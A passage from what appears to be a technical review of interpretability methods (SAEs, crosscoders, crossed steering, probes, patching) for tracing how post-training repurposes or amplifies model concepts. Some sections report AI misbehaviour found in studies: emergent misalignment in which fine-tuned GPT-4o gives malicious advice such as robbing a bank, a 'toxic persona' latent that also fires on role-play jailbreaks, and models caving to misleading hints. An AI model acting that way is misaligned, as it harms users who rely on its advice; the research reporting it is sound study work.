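Suppose instead that danger stays where it is and that u was (0.8, −0.6, 0) in the base model. The dot product was then 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so danger had no effect on refusal. Post-training turns u to (0.8, 0.6, 0), and danger begins to promote refusal at 0.96 per unit. Post-training has clearly repurposed danger, but the global distance is 0 because danger hasn't moved. If the other concepts haven't moved either, the local change is also 0 and danger has the same neighbours as before.

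A concept can also begin to fire on new inputs without its decoder vector turning, as in the earlier lock-picking example. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a case in which firing changed substantially while the activations seemed to stay nearly the same. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones. Passing both sets through the same frozen SAE kept every decoder vector fixed, but the similarity between the two lists of firing strengths was only 0.56.

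Geometry helps explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.56. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are about 16° apart, so the new activation has a component perpendicular to the old one that is about 28% of the new one's length. That is enough to push many latents across their firing thresholds. Some of the change may also come from the SAE working less well on the new activations. Either way, an average similarity close to 1 is poor evidence that post-training left the concepts unchanged.

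Neighbours are also an imperfect guide to a concept's role because concepts with very different directions can still affect each other. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied this within a single small model, Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a latent already in the residual stream and a latent in the output of the next layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) together predict a third latent after that layer. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the third latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

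They found 38,125 strong effects. In 88% of them, neither of the two earlier latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the latent they affected, and in 62% neither reached 0.4. Still, 70% of effects were strong when the MLP latent and the affected latent had a similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. The problem was milder in a partial test on the larger Gemma-3-4B, where both similarities were below 0.7 in 54% of the strong effects and below 0.4 in 19%.

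Droste and colleagues compared different latents in neighbouring layers of one model, not the same latent before and after post-training, so their percentages don't apply directly to post-training. But they suggest that a list of a concept's nearest neighbours leaves out many of the concepts that it influences. Post-training could connect danger to refusal while the two directions remain far apart, and neither the local measure nor a count of shared neighbours would detect the new connection.

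## Measuring when a concept becomes active

To find out whether a concept has begun to fire on different text, researchers run the same text through the model before and after post-training, encode the activations with the same SAE, and compare where each latent fires. The two most common summary statistics, firing rate and mean activation, can stay the same even when a latent fires on different text.

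### What rates and averages leave out

Let xₜ be a latent's activation on token t in the base model and yₜ its activation on the same token in the post-trained model, for N tokens in all. The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the latent is above zero, and the mean activation is the sum of its activations divided by N. In the example below, the danger latent has the same firing rate and mean in both models, although post-training has replaced every context in which it fires. (For simplicity, each text counts as one token.)

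| Text | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| News of an explosion | 5 | 0 |
| Label on a bottle of bleach | 4 | 0 |
| Report of a factory accident | 3 | 0 |
| Request to pick a lock | 0 | 5 |
| Request for a fake prescription | 0 | 4 |
| Request to read someone's email | 0 | 3 |
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Football result | 0 | 0 |
| Firing rate | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Mean activation | 1.5 | 1.5 |

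Measures that compare the models token by token do pick up the change. *From Weights to Features* averages the absolute change, Σ|yₜ − xₜ|/N, so that rises and falls can't cancel out. Here it is 24/8 = 3, while the change in the mean is 0. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²),

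where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. For the danger latent, r is −18/32, or about −0.56. The overlap between the two sets of texts on which the latent fires (their Jaccard similarity) is 0/6, or 0.

Suppose instead that post-training had doubled the latent's activation on the three original texts and changed nothing else. The mean absolute change would be 1.5, but the correlation and the overlap would both be 1. A high correlation together with a higher mean is a good sign of amplification. A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the correlation and the overlap also fall if the latent begins to fire on reports of floods and train crashes as well, even though these are the same kind of text as the originals.

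An auditor has to read the texts in which a latent fires. The tokens on which the latent fires fall into three groups: kept (it fires in both models), lost (only in the base model) and gained (only in the post-trained model). If the texts around the gained tokens resemble those around the kept and lost ones, post-training has amplified the concept. If the kept and lost tokens come from news reports, for example, and the gained ones come from user requests, post-training has probably repurposed the concept. It's best to sample weak activations as well as strong ones, because a latent's strongest examples can stay the same while the rest change.

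When a latent fires rarely, a low overlap should be compared with the overlap between random sets of the same size, because a latent that fires on a random 1% of tokens in each model has an expected overlap of only about 0.005. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this comparison for latents from different dictionaries and finds that random sets routinely fall below its cut-off of 0.1. Even between two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds, 68% of latents had no match above that cut-off. Firing patterns are therefore much easier to compare within one dictionary.

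In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary that several models can share, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. They trained it on four base models of about a billion parameters and later attached Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, leaving the existing latents fixed. For the median latent, activations in the instruct model correlated at 0.786 with those in the base models, and 31 of its 50 strongest tokens were the same. The four base models agreed with each other about equally well (0.785 and 31.5). This suggests that old concepts largely keep their contexts on web text. The evidence is weak, though, because Ognev and colleagues trained the instruct model's encoder to pick the same latents as the base models, which could have hidden real changes. They also didn't test conversations, where most of the new contexts would probably appear.

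### Feature drift in six pairs of models

Galichin and colleagues make the most direct case that post-training changes when old concepts fire, which they call feature drift. They compared the base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each pair, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models, kept the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and applied the frozen base SAE to both sets of activations.

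They then computed two ratios. The explained ratio is

ER = ‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖² / ‖hᶜ − hᵇ‖²,

where hᵇ and hᶜ are the base and chat activations and ĥᶜ is the SAE's reconstruction of hᶜ, with the numerator and denominator each averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio, IR, is the Jaccard similarity between the set of latents active on a token in the base model and the set active on the same token in the chat model. Across models and layers, ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents fire on each token, an IR of 0.1 means that the two models share about 18 of them, and an IR of 0.5 means about 67.

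Galichin and colleagues reason that if the base dictionary can describe the chat model's activations, but only by using different latents, then post-training has reassigned old concepts rather than created new ones.

Neither ratio can rule out additions, because an added concept can produce the same result, as the toy dictionary shows. In the lock-picking example, post-training added a concept C that the dictionary lacked, which moved the activation from (0, 1.2, 1.6) to (3.2, −1.2, 1.6). The best reconstruction from the danger and request latents has a squared error of 13.3, and the squared distance between the two models' activations is 16, so ER is 0.83, which is below 1. Only the request latent fires in the base model and both fire in the post-trained one, so IR is 0.5. By the same reasoning, we would conclude that danger has drifted to requests about picking locks, although the whole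 change came from C. A dictionary with 65,536 latents could approximate C much more closely, which would lower ER further.

Keeping only tokens with a cosine below 0.9 also lowers ER. For two activations of equal length, the squared distance is 0.04 of the squared length at a cosine of 0.98, 0.2 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.7. If the SAE's error were always 0.2 of the squared length, ER would be 5 at a cosine of 0.98, 1 at 0.9 and 0.33 at 0.7. Galichin and colleagues excluded more than four-fifths of the tokens, and ER would be highest, and so worst, on those tokens.

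### How easily active latents change

A low intersection ratio could also be partly noise. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the same ratio within single models, using 27 SAEs from eight models and 1,000 short prompts. They changed each prompt slightly and compared the latents active at the end of the same phrase. The average ratio was 0.78 when they replaced a minor word, 0.69 when they added punctuation, and only 0.38 when they wrapped the prompt in a simple format, for example by putting "Prompt:" in front of it. The last figure is within the range that Galichin and colleagues found between base and chat models.

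Galichin and colleagues used identical text, so formatting can't explain their low ratios. But Mei and Ma's result shows that a large turnover in latents doesn't require a large change in meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found much the same when they put adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20–60% of the latents that had fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it. In a small Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were now close to zero, and few were strongly negative. A slight change in the activation might be enough to switch such latents on or off.

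Bolik and colleagues also point out that when an SAE allows a fixed number of active latents, each newly active latent displaces another. Galichin's SAEs work this way. If ten of the 100 active latents on a token are new, ten old ones must have stopped firing, and the ratio falls to 90/110, or 0.82, even if the old concepts are still present.

Duan's experiment gives a better idea of how much noise to expect when the model itself changes. Duan compressed Gemma-2-2B by rounding its weights, which teaches the model nothing, and applied the same frozen SAE to the same tokens before and after. With weights rounded to 8 bits, 99.1% of the latents in regular use kept a correlation above 0.9. At 6 bits only 51.3% did, although the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by just 4%. Of the weakest quarter of latents, ranked by peak activation, 5% stayed above 0.9, compared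 with 92% of the strongest quarter. But no latent fell below 0.5, so a correlation that low in a strong latent would be more convincing evidence of a real change. Fine-tuning might disturb a model more than rounding does, so 0.5 is only a rough guide.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* has the same problem. The paper shifts the original model's activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them, and counts the latents that switch on or off. For every task, some of these latents had no apparent connection to what the model was learning. The paper concludes that fine-tuning may also alter concepts unrelated to the task. But a random shift of the same size would also switch latents that were near their thresholds, and the paper doesn't report how many.

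All of this assumes the dictionary still works on the new model. It did for Galichin's six pairs, but *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, which matches images with captions, pushed the SAE's unexplained variance above 1. At that point, whether an individual latent fires is very weak evidence about the concepts.

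### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues also looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. This direction is the chat model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones. If post-training built refusal from concepts the base model already had, we should be able to construct this direction from base-SAE latents that fire on harmful requests in the chat model but mostly don't in the base model.

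To test this, they ranked the latents in each model by how much more each one fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They then took the top k latents from each list and found the combination of their decoder vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.

| Number of latents (k) | Cosine, latents chosen on the chat model | Cosine, latents chosen on the base model |
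|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five latents appeared on both lists of 64. In causal tests on the chat model, the combination of latents chosen on that model strongly affected refusal, while the combination chosen on the base model affected it much less. Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from existing latents that post-training has made responsive to harmful requests.

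The match is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give an average cosine of at most about 0.17. But with a cosine of 0.51, the match accounts for only 0.51², or about 26%, of the direction's squared length. The rest could include a new concept, or it could consist of old latents that the method leaves out, such as those that fire more on harmless requests or rank below the top 64.

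The closer match between the refusal direction and the latents chosen on the chat model is also weaker evidence than it looks. The refusal direction is a difference between the chat model's activations, and the chat list contains the latents that differ most in the same model. These latents would match the direction better than the base list even if they were only standing in for a new concept, as danger did for C. The causal test doesn't settle this either, because a vector that points partly along the refusal direction will influence refusal regardless of what its component latents originally meant.

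The chat model received its template and the base model received a plain instruction, so the two weren't compared on identical text. This difference in formatting may partly explain why they shared so few latents, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Two lists of 64 latents with five in common have an overlap of 0.04, far below the 0.38 that Mei and Ma found for a simple wrapper. Still, lists ranked by a difference between prompts may be noisier than sets of active latents.

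I would want to know what the 59 latents found only on the chat list fire on in ordinary text in the base model.

The case for repurposing is strong if the features fire on crime reports and warnings, but if they fire on unrelated things, they are more likely to be approximating something new. Galichin and colleagues don't report the contexts in which the features fire.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder lets one concept fire at different times in the two models, so it can show contexts gained and lost directly. For each concept it has three linked latents: a shared one that fires in both models, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone. If their firing strengths are fˢ, fᵇ and fᶜ, the concept adds

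(fˢ + fᵇ)wᵇ to the base reconstruction and (fˢ + fᶜ)wᶜ to the chat reconstruction.

The crosscoder uses the same two decoder vectors, wᵇ and wᶜ, wherever the concept is active, so the concept doesn't need twin latents. Training penalizes separate firing more than joint firing, so the crosscoder uses the shared latent where it can.

Researchers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 of these groups on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mix of web text and conversations. They counted how often each latent fired, then divided each group's base-only and chat-only counts by its shared count. For example, a concept that fires 1,000 times in both models, 20 times in the base model alone and 200 times in the chat model alone has ratios of 0.02 and 0.2. Most concepts with high chat ratios had an obvious use in an assistant, such as recognising instructions, refusing, agreeing to help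 or writing step-by-step lists.

The best published example of a change in contexts is one of the refusal concepts, whose chat-only latent fired on an assistant's refusals and whose base-only latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. Another refusal concept, with a chat ratio of about 0.2, fired on refusals in both models, but in the base model these refusals appeared in question-and-answer text from the web. The researchers suggest that the chat model's refusals combine several kinds of refusal and caution that the base model already represented. When they instead looked for the base decoder vectors nearest to a standard crosscoder's chat-only latents, they found nothing they could interpret.

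The disclaimer example fits the definition of a repurposed concept well, but it is based on a handful of the strongest activations. The researchers also took the chat-only examples from conversations and the base-only examples from web text, so part of the contrast may come from the difference in texts. Examining both latents on the same mixture of conversations and web text would remove this doubt.

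The count ratios also don't separate new contexts from stronger activation in old ones. Suppose the danger concept fires at 2 in the base model and at 5 in the chat model on the same token. The crosscoder can represent this with the shared latent at 2 and the chat-only latent at 3, which adds to the chat-only count even though the concept was active in both models. A better count of gained contexts would include only tokens where the chat-only latent fires and the shared one doesn't.

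Even when a concept really fires on different tokens after post-training, it may still mark the same context. One concept marked the end of an exchange between a user and an assistant in both the base model and the chat model. It fired mostly on the line break before "User:" in the base model and mostly on the special marker that ends a text in the chat model, so the token overlap was low.

The researchers found no concept that looked completely new. For every chat-only latent that fired, its shared partner fired on more tokens. They caution that the extra penalty on separate firing encourages this result, and suspect a smaller penalty might reveal some new concepts.

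### Amplification under reinforcement learning

The clearest published case of amplification comes from reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* introduces Fixed-SAE Track, the method described earlier that applies one pooled SAE to every checkpoint. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems for 600 steps, rewarding only correct answers in a required format. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern a later stage of post-training. The researchers measured each latent's mean activation at the last token of the prompt and defined its drift as the mean after training minus the mean before.

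Only about ten latents changed substantially, mostly in late layers. The ones that increased respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. The ones that decreased respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. The Jaccard overlap between the latents active before and after training was 0.716. With 32 active latents per prompt, that means keeping about 27 of them, if the overlap is an average over prompts. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the latents' drifts had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so the algorithms shared a broad pattern of change but differed in the details.

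Supervised fine-tuning can produce changes that are just as concentrated. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training on mathematics examples mostly affected a small subset of latents, and that setting these to zero harmed mathematical performance much more than zeroing random ones. But changes in a small set of latents could come from either amplification or repurposing.

To find out whether the formatting latents mattered, the researchers behind Fixed-SAE Track steered the original model with them.

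| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

They state that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In this table, steering raises accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, against 12.5 for reinforcement learning, but the confidence intervals are wide and the steering result is for the best of four strengths. At the highest strength, accuracy fell to zero. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to present answers in a format that earned the reward, since the share of correct answers in any format rose by only 3.3 points.

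Whether this counts as amplification depends on the latents' effects and the contexts in which they activate. The steering result is good evidence that the effects already existed, because the original model's later layers turned these directions into formatted answers without further training. Few-shot prompting (including worked examples in the prompt) also shifted latents in a similar pattern to reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.46. This suggests the model could already use many of these latents this way when given a suitable prompt.

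The evidence about contexts is weaker because drift is only a change in mean activation. The researchers also measured drift at the end of the prompt but named the latents from the text the model generated. A latent for paragraph breaks might have begun to fire before the answer starts, where it used to be inactive, and this would also raise the mean. Amplification is still the more natural interpretation for latents that fire on formatting and produce formatting. Listing the contexts each latent gained, on both ordinary text and mathematics problems, would test this interpretation.

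There is also a theoretical reason to expect amplification. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) explains that when training maximises a reward with a penalty for departing from the original model, the ideal result is the original model's output probabilities reweighted by the reward. This result describes only the outputs, so the concepts behind them could still change.

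Results from a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fit this account. The researchers took 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but that it solved after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct.

After another 2,000 training steps, the share of answers that were correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting. The researchers also identified a group of latents that the model needs for arithmetic. These stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but gradually faded in the original. This looks like amplification too, since the same latents fire for longer on the same kind of problem. But holding them at a fixed strength in the original model raised accuracy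 by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Accuracy may depend on the latents firing at the right moments, or reinforcement learning may have changed how later layers use them, which would count as repurposing.

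## Testing what a concept causes in each model

To detect a change in a concept's readout (how later layers use it), researchers have to alter the concept's strength in each model and observe how the output changes, because comparing firing patterns can't reveal such a change.

### The crossed steering test

In the crossed steering test, the researcher derives one direction from the base model and one from the post-trained model, then adds each direction to each model, which gives four results.

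A common way to derive a direction is the difference of means. Both models read the same texts, some of which contain the behaviour under study. For each model, the direction is

v = (mean activation just before the behaviour) − (mean activation over all comparable tokens).

If B(m) is the rate at which model m shows the behaviour, the effect of adding v at strength α is

E = B(m with αv added) − B(m).

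The doses have to be comparable across the two models. Gemma's chat model, for example, has larger activations than its base model, so a vector of the same length would disturb the chat model less. Setting each dose as a fraction of the model's typical activation length corrects for this.

| Base direction in base model | Post-trained direction in base model | Base direction in post-trained model | Post-trained direction in post-trained model | Likely explanation |
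|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | Effect | Effect | The readout is the same, so the concept is unchanged, amplified or firing on new inputs |
| None | None | Effect | Effect | Both models have the concept, but only the post-trained one turns it into the behaviour: repurposed |
| None | None | None | Effect | Only the post-trained model yields a working direction: possibly added |
| None | Effect | None | Effect | The base model's later layers can respond, but its activations on these texts lack the direction: possibly added, or an old concept that fires elsewhere |

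Amplified concepts and concepts that have only gained new inputs both belong in the first row. Steering sets a concept's strength by hand, so it can't show when the concept fires naturally. To tell the two cases apart, you have to compare the texts on which the concept fires in each model. If all four effects are the same in kind but larger in the post-trained model, its later layers have become more sensitive to the concept, which is closer to amplification than to repurposing.

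In the earlier toy example, the danger latent keeps its direction, but a later layer begins to turn it into refusal. This would produce the second row. Adding danger at strength 5 would not change refusal in the base model but would raise it by 4.8 in the post-trained model.

### Backtracking in a reasoning model

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) tested all four combinations on backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning text from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

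The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. The labels came from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which sorted reasoning into behaviours such as deduction and testing examples. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on the same answers and computed a direction for each model from its activations at layer 10 of 32. They used the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, which usually covers the start of the previous sentence, because directions from there worked better than those from the backtrack itself.

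| | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Direction from the reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking, to a similar degree |

This pattern fits a repurposed concept because the base model already had a direction that could trigger backtracking, but only the reasoning model's later layers used it to do so. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" in the output, so its effect must depend on further processing.

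The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of 42°). That is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but it's weak evidence of a shared concept of backtracking. Both models read the same tokens and have related weights, so their difference-of-means directions for almost any property of the text might match this well. The stronger evidence is that the base model's direction causes backtracking in the reasoning model.

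In the reasoning model, Ward and colleagues compared the base-derived backtracking direction with five alternatives: the mean activation, random noise, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and directions for deduction and for setting up the problem. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect than any of them. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent. The reasoning model may tend to reconsider whenever something disturbs its activations, so only the part of a direction's effect that exceeds the effect of same-sized noise should be attributed to the concept.

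Part of the measured increase may not be backtracking, because the outcome measure was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o classified 63% of the keyword-flagged sentences generated without steering as backtracking, but only 48% of those generated at the highest steering strength checked. The researchers judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be genuine backtracking.

It's also unclear what the old concept was. The direction was active across much of the text, even where there was no backtracking, and some backtracking occurred where the direction was absent. Steering with it caused backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and the other signals could include added concepts. They studied only one pair of models, and they present the result mainly as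 proof that such a direction can exist in a base model.

### What a null result in the base model shows

When steering has no effect in the base model, the later layers may be the cause, but so may the direction, the steering strength, the prompt or how the researcher measures the behaviour.

Directions computed from averages often fail even when the model can produce the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared them with vectors trained to produce the behaviour, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The best of six extracted variants came close to the trained vectors only for writing in bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). For writing in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic, the extracted directions scored no better than the unsteered model, while the trained vectors reached 0.19 to 0.43. A null result from an averaged direction in one model alone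 is therefore weak evidence that the model can't produce the behaviour. Ward's null result is more informative because the same vectors worked in the reasoning model.

The prompt format can also hide a behavior the base model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied "caving", in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Four of six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to give up and appeared to resist the hints. In plain text, base models caved often. When the base and post-trained versions were both tested in chat format, post-training seemed to increase caving in four models, but in plain text the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

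Keyword counts for backtracking could have a similar problem, because a base model that rarely writes "Wait" might use other words when it reconsiders. Before interpreting a null result, one should check that the base model can produce the behaviour in the chosen format, for example after a few worked examples in the prompt. If it can, and the same direction works in the post-trained model at the same relative dose, the null result is good evidence that the readout has changed. It isn't evidence that the base model lacks the concept, since a model can represent a concept without producing the behaviour being measured.

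Training a vector inside the base model gives a more demanding test. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this for nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model, then trained one vector per category to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text, and the reasoning model determines when to add which vector. They measured the share of the gap in mathematics scores that the hybrid closes:

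gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On average, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models' scores when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. If a base model scored 40% and its reasoning version 80%, the hybrids would score about 70% and 44%, respectively. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning adds new ones.

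The difference is large, but the second conclusion is less certain. The vectors had to reproduce the reasoning model's exact next token, so a low score could partly reflect a new writing style. Recovery rose from almost nothing in the two smallest fine-tuned pairs to 15–20% at 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests recovery depends on the base model's size. The hybrids also used the reasoning model at every step, which makes a high score less impressive.

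Ward's pair is also one of the fine-tuned pairs in Venhoff's study, but one paper describes its training as repurposing and the other as installing something new. Both descriptions can be right, because the direction that triggers backtracking was already in the base model, while the later computation that responds to it may be new. In this report's terms, the concept is repurposed, but an auditor should also record that its readout may rely on new computation.

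### Steering with misaligned personas

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a case in which the readout seems to have stayed the same. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or incorrect car advice, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, one version suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

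The researchers trained an SAE on pretraining text and applied it to the model before and after the narrow fine-tuning. From the SAE's 2.1 million latents, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and steered GPT-4o with each. Of the ten latents that produced the most misalignment, the strongest was one they call the "toxic persona" latent. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role.

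Adding the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions give fewer. The effect therefore has the same sign before and after fine-tuning. Whether it has the same size is unknown, because the two tests had different starting points and used different strengths. In each test, Wang and colleagues chose the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. A full test would add and subtract the latent in both models at matched strengths, but subtraction could hardly lower the original model's rate of misaligned answers, which is already low.

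The selection also favoured latents with an unchanged readout, because the final ten had to cause misalignment in the original GPT-4o. A latent that gained this effect only through fine-tuning, as the backtracking direction seems to have done, would have failed that step. So the ten latents don't show that fine-tuning generally leaves readouts unchanged. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same pair of tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, adding latents to the aligned versions and subtracting them from the misaligned ones.

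Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies personas the model learned in pretraining. This is plausible, but we can't tell from an average rise in activation whether the personas also became active in new contexts. If the toxic persona latent fires on the malicious answers, fine-tuning has amplified it, because those answers resemble the villains' quotations in pretraining text. If the latent already fires on a harmless question before the answer begins, fine-tuning has repurposed it.

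A direction can also come from the difference between the two models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations at a given layer from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts, then adds the difference to the original model. If this produces misalignment, the original model's later layers were already able to respond to the change. But the difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed at that layer, so it doesn't isolate a single concept.

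Two concepts can give different results in the same pair of models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models and worked well when transferred between them. The refusal direction differed between the models, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model.

### Separating representation from readout

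Steering shows what a direction can cause, but not whether the model uses that direction in its ordinary answers. Researchers can help answer that question with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. If the probe predicts the property correctly but the model's own answers get it wrong, the activations contain the information but the model doesn't use it well.

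Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. There were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored probes and answers on the same scale,

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1.35 means an AUC of 83%, and −1 means 24%, so that the model ranks the texts mostly backwards.

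The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on chats, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on summaries. Many of the models' answers were near or below chance, even though Laubrock scored the relative probability of the two answers rather than the chosen word. Both versions of each model got the same plain prompt. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.56. Starting from chance, a drop of this size would lower the AUC from 50% to about 41%.

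The average fell in all six pairs, though only slightly in two. Individual results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a fall with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

These probes show that the activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers, but not that the models had a concept of AI authorship. Classifiers using only word frequencies did as well or better, and a probe trained on newspaper segments ranked the chats backwards in several models. The information was largely ordinary features of style, which differed from one kind of text to another.

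To locate the effect of post-training, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. No learned map was needed because both models started from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, an openly developed 8-billion-parameter model, had a d′ of 0.43, and the supervised fine-tuned version had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. The early layers therefore mattered most, although one might expect a change in readout to be near the output.

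Both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself affects the scores. Laubrock also tested the hybrids on factual statements that both original models judged about equally well, and the hybrids behaved normally. This control is only partly reassuring, because stitching may more easily disturb judgements that are near chance, like those about authorship.

Activation patching is more selective. It runs both models on the same prompt and copies the activations of one into the other, at one layer and only for chosen tokens. The question came after the text in Laubrock's prompt, so patching could separate the model's representation of the text from what it later does with that representation. At layer 16 of Apertus, the results were:

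| Model receiving the activations | Own d′ | After copying activations on the text | After copying activations on the question that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

An effect's share of the difference between the models is the change that patching causes divided by the gap between their unpatched scores. Copying the base model's question activations into the fine-tuned model gives (0.41 + 0.04) / (0.43 + 0.04), or 96%. Copying the text activations moved the score slightly in the wrong direction. OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern at this layer.

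In the lower layers of Apertus, copying the text activations transferred roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the difference, which suggests that post-training changed more than the readout in that model. In OLMo 2, copying them transferred none of the difference at any layer. By layer 16, the question tokens have already drawn on the text in every layer below, so their activations include any changes made there. Patching only the middle of a network can therefore make an early change in representation look like a change in readout.

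### When post-training repairs the readout

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could classify these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly. The maximum d′ on this test is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model | Largest share of the repair from the statement's activations |
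|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | Not tested |

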